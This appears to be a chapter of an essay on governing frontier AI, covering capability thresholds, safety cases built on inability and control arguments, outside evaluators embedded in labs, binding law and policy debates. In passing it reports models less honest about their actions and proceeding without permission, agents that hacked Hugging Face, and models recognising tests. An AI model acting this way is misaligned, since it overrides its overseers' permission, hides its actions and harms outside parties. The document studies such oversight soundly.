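Developers often first ask whether a model is capable of serious harm. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for improving AI itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its safeguards partly because of early evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity.

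Thresholds are useful because they set in advance what action a company will take in response to a test result. But they only determine when a company needs more protection, and it still needs evidence that the protection works. Thresholds also rely on capability tests, so it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed one when its time horizon could be 11 hours or 270 hours.

Some companies also publish risk reports, which explain how their models could cause severe harm and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders sometimes review these reports. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. The company still chooses the question and writes the first answer, but publishing its argument lets critics challenge specific claims.

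### Safety cases for agents

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the safety case, familiar from driverless cars, to AI developers, who would have to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since worked on several forms of the argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't cause a particular harm even if somebody wants it to. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might try to cause harm but claims that monitoring and other limits would stop it.

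An inability argument, which claims that the model can't cause the harm, is simpler but fails once a model becomes capable enough. A control argument, which claims that safeguards would prevent the harm, can hold for longer. Its evidence comes from exercises in which a red team, a group acting as the attacker, tries to make the model cause harm despite the safeguards. The developer must show that the red team tried hard enough and that the safeguards work as well in real use as they did in the exercise. Both are hard to show if the model can do things the red team didn't think of.

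In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Under the guidelines, developers must show how they train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, with limits beyond which further training would be blocked. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's use inside or outside the company.

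OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training include a good defence against the confirmation bias that Nancy Leveson warned about. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, somebody from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Each senior reviewer then has a veto. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. Everyone involved works for the company that wants to train the model, so the dissenting report will be much more useful if outsiders can read it.

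Specialists in older industries are not yet convinced by how AI researchers use the term "safety case". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases for frontier AI have departed from established methods and should learn from them. A developer that calls any collection of test results a safety case gains the term's prestige without much of the rigour it implies. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. As with Waymo, outsiders can assess the company's method more easily than its evidence.

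According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. That is good evidence that the company's internal tests can stop a release, although the company also decided what counted as failing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

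Outside evaluators have begun working inside the laboratories. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may publicly object. Other evaluators have less access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

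OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that they will get access to things like unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the work. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months testing four claims, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

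- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough for the evaluators to find one false, a clear advantage over a general claim that a model poses no unreasonable risk.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for this work exist yet. The messages matter because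 only some staff knew about the early warnings before the Hugging Face incident. A reviewer who sees only approved documents could easily miss that sort of problem.

An earlier pilot shows that giving outside evaluators access can expose flaws. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, examined OpenAI's monitoring system and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary.

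Companies can also limit an investigation by defining its scope. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July of the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the intrusion happened in that week, but the warnings in May and the discovery on 19 July fell outside it.

Anthropic compares its evaluators with the government examiners who work inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank, unlike an AI company, can't choose its examiner or ask it to leave. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

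### What is binding?

Much of the checking of advanced AI depends on voluntary commitments. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains. OpenAI links its new evaluators to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. Companies' safety policies have included conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but the companies wrote those policies and can change them.

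California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices fit both laws. Neither law sets a maximum failure rate or requires a regulator's approval before release, so neither works like the FDA's approval of a defibrillator.

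Courts may define some limits after incidents occur. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The state has yet to prove its case, and a judgment would come long after the events.

Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. But the company's proposal for international standards would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Without some power to refuse permission, a regulator could do little more than object to a safety case it found unconvincing.

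### A stricter and different standard

Many AI safety researchers think that advanced AI should meet a stricter standard than other software. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that developers should have to show that their systems' risks are acceptable, so that regulators don't have to prove danger. Waiting for a catastrophe to provide the evidence is unwise if the harm could be irreversible. Ordinary test results are also weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

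One objection is that nobody could meet such a standard. Three million checked trials are impractical for most purposes, and a regulator could use an impossible requirement to ban anything it disliked. Supporters can reply that the evidence required may depend on how much authority the system is given. An agent that drafts emails for a person to send needs far less evidence than one that administers a hospital's computers, and a developer can reduce what it has to prove by limiting what the agent can access.

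A different standard for advanced AI can also be a weaker one. If developers replace error rates with long arguments that only their own staff can check, they will have less to prove than the maker of an eye test. If frontier AI is hard to test, that is a reason to give it less authority until the tests improve, and developers should still count the errors they can.

### Governing AI like other technology

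Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that this is because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They use Epic's first sepsis model to show that tools that look good in development can perform worse than expected in use.

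Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety doesn't depend on the model alone. The same model can write an honest marketing email or a fraudulent one, and it often lacks the context needed to distinguish them. Defences therefore belong largely where the harm would occur, such as in email filters, banks and hospitals. This favours regulation sector by sector. A medical regulator knows how much harm a missed bleeding ulcer can do, while a single regulator for every use of AI would have to learn medicine, driving and criminal justice. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

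The Hugging Face incident poses a problem for the sectoral part of this view. It happened inside a developer's own tests, before any hospital, bank or court had decided to use the main model, so no sector's regulator would have examined it. But the incident also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the measures OpenAI now recommends, such as better isolation, monitoring and quicker responses to warnings, are mostly familiar from computer security. The incident doesn't show that such ordinary precautions are useless, since they could have prevented it.

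Sectoral regulation also depends on how strong each sector's rules are. Carmakers must report crashes, but Louisiana made parole depend on a score without stating how accurate it had to be, and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene in Utah's prescribing pilots. Rules for developers could cover training and testing, and the facts developers disclosed would help a hospital or court decide whether to use the resulting system. The two approaches conflict mainly when people propose one as a replacement for the other.

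### Do future systems distract from present harms?

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe takes attention from people whom algorithms are harming now. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers made this argument in response to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. Companies may also benefit when legislators debate a hypothetical superintelligence, because legislators then demand less of the products those companies sell today.

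Talk of AI's existential risks doesn't seem to distract the public from its immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. However, the experiments measured people's concerns, and the critics are mostly talking about limited money, expert time and legislators' attention. For example, a statistician who spends a year studying whether AI systems can tell when they are being tested can't spend that year studying parole scores.

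The two kinds of work share some methods. Planting errors to test a supervisor is useful for both radiologists and AI monitors, and a right to publish unwelcome findings would help researchers who study risk scores and those who study agents. The distinction between present and future harm is also shifting, since Hugging Face was a real victim in 2026.

The critics' case is strongest when the neglected evidence would be easy to collect. Louisiana, for example, already holds the records it needs to publish TIGER's false positive rate, and any competent statistician could calculate it. Testing a frontier agent for rare disasters, by contrast, may take years of research into methods that don't yet exist.
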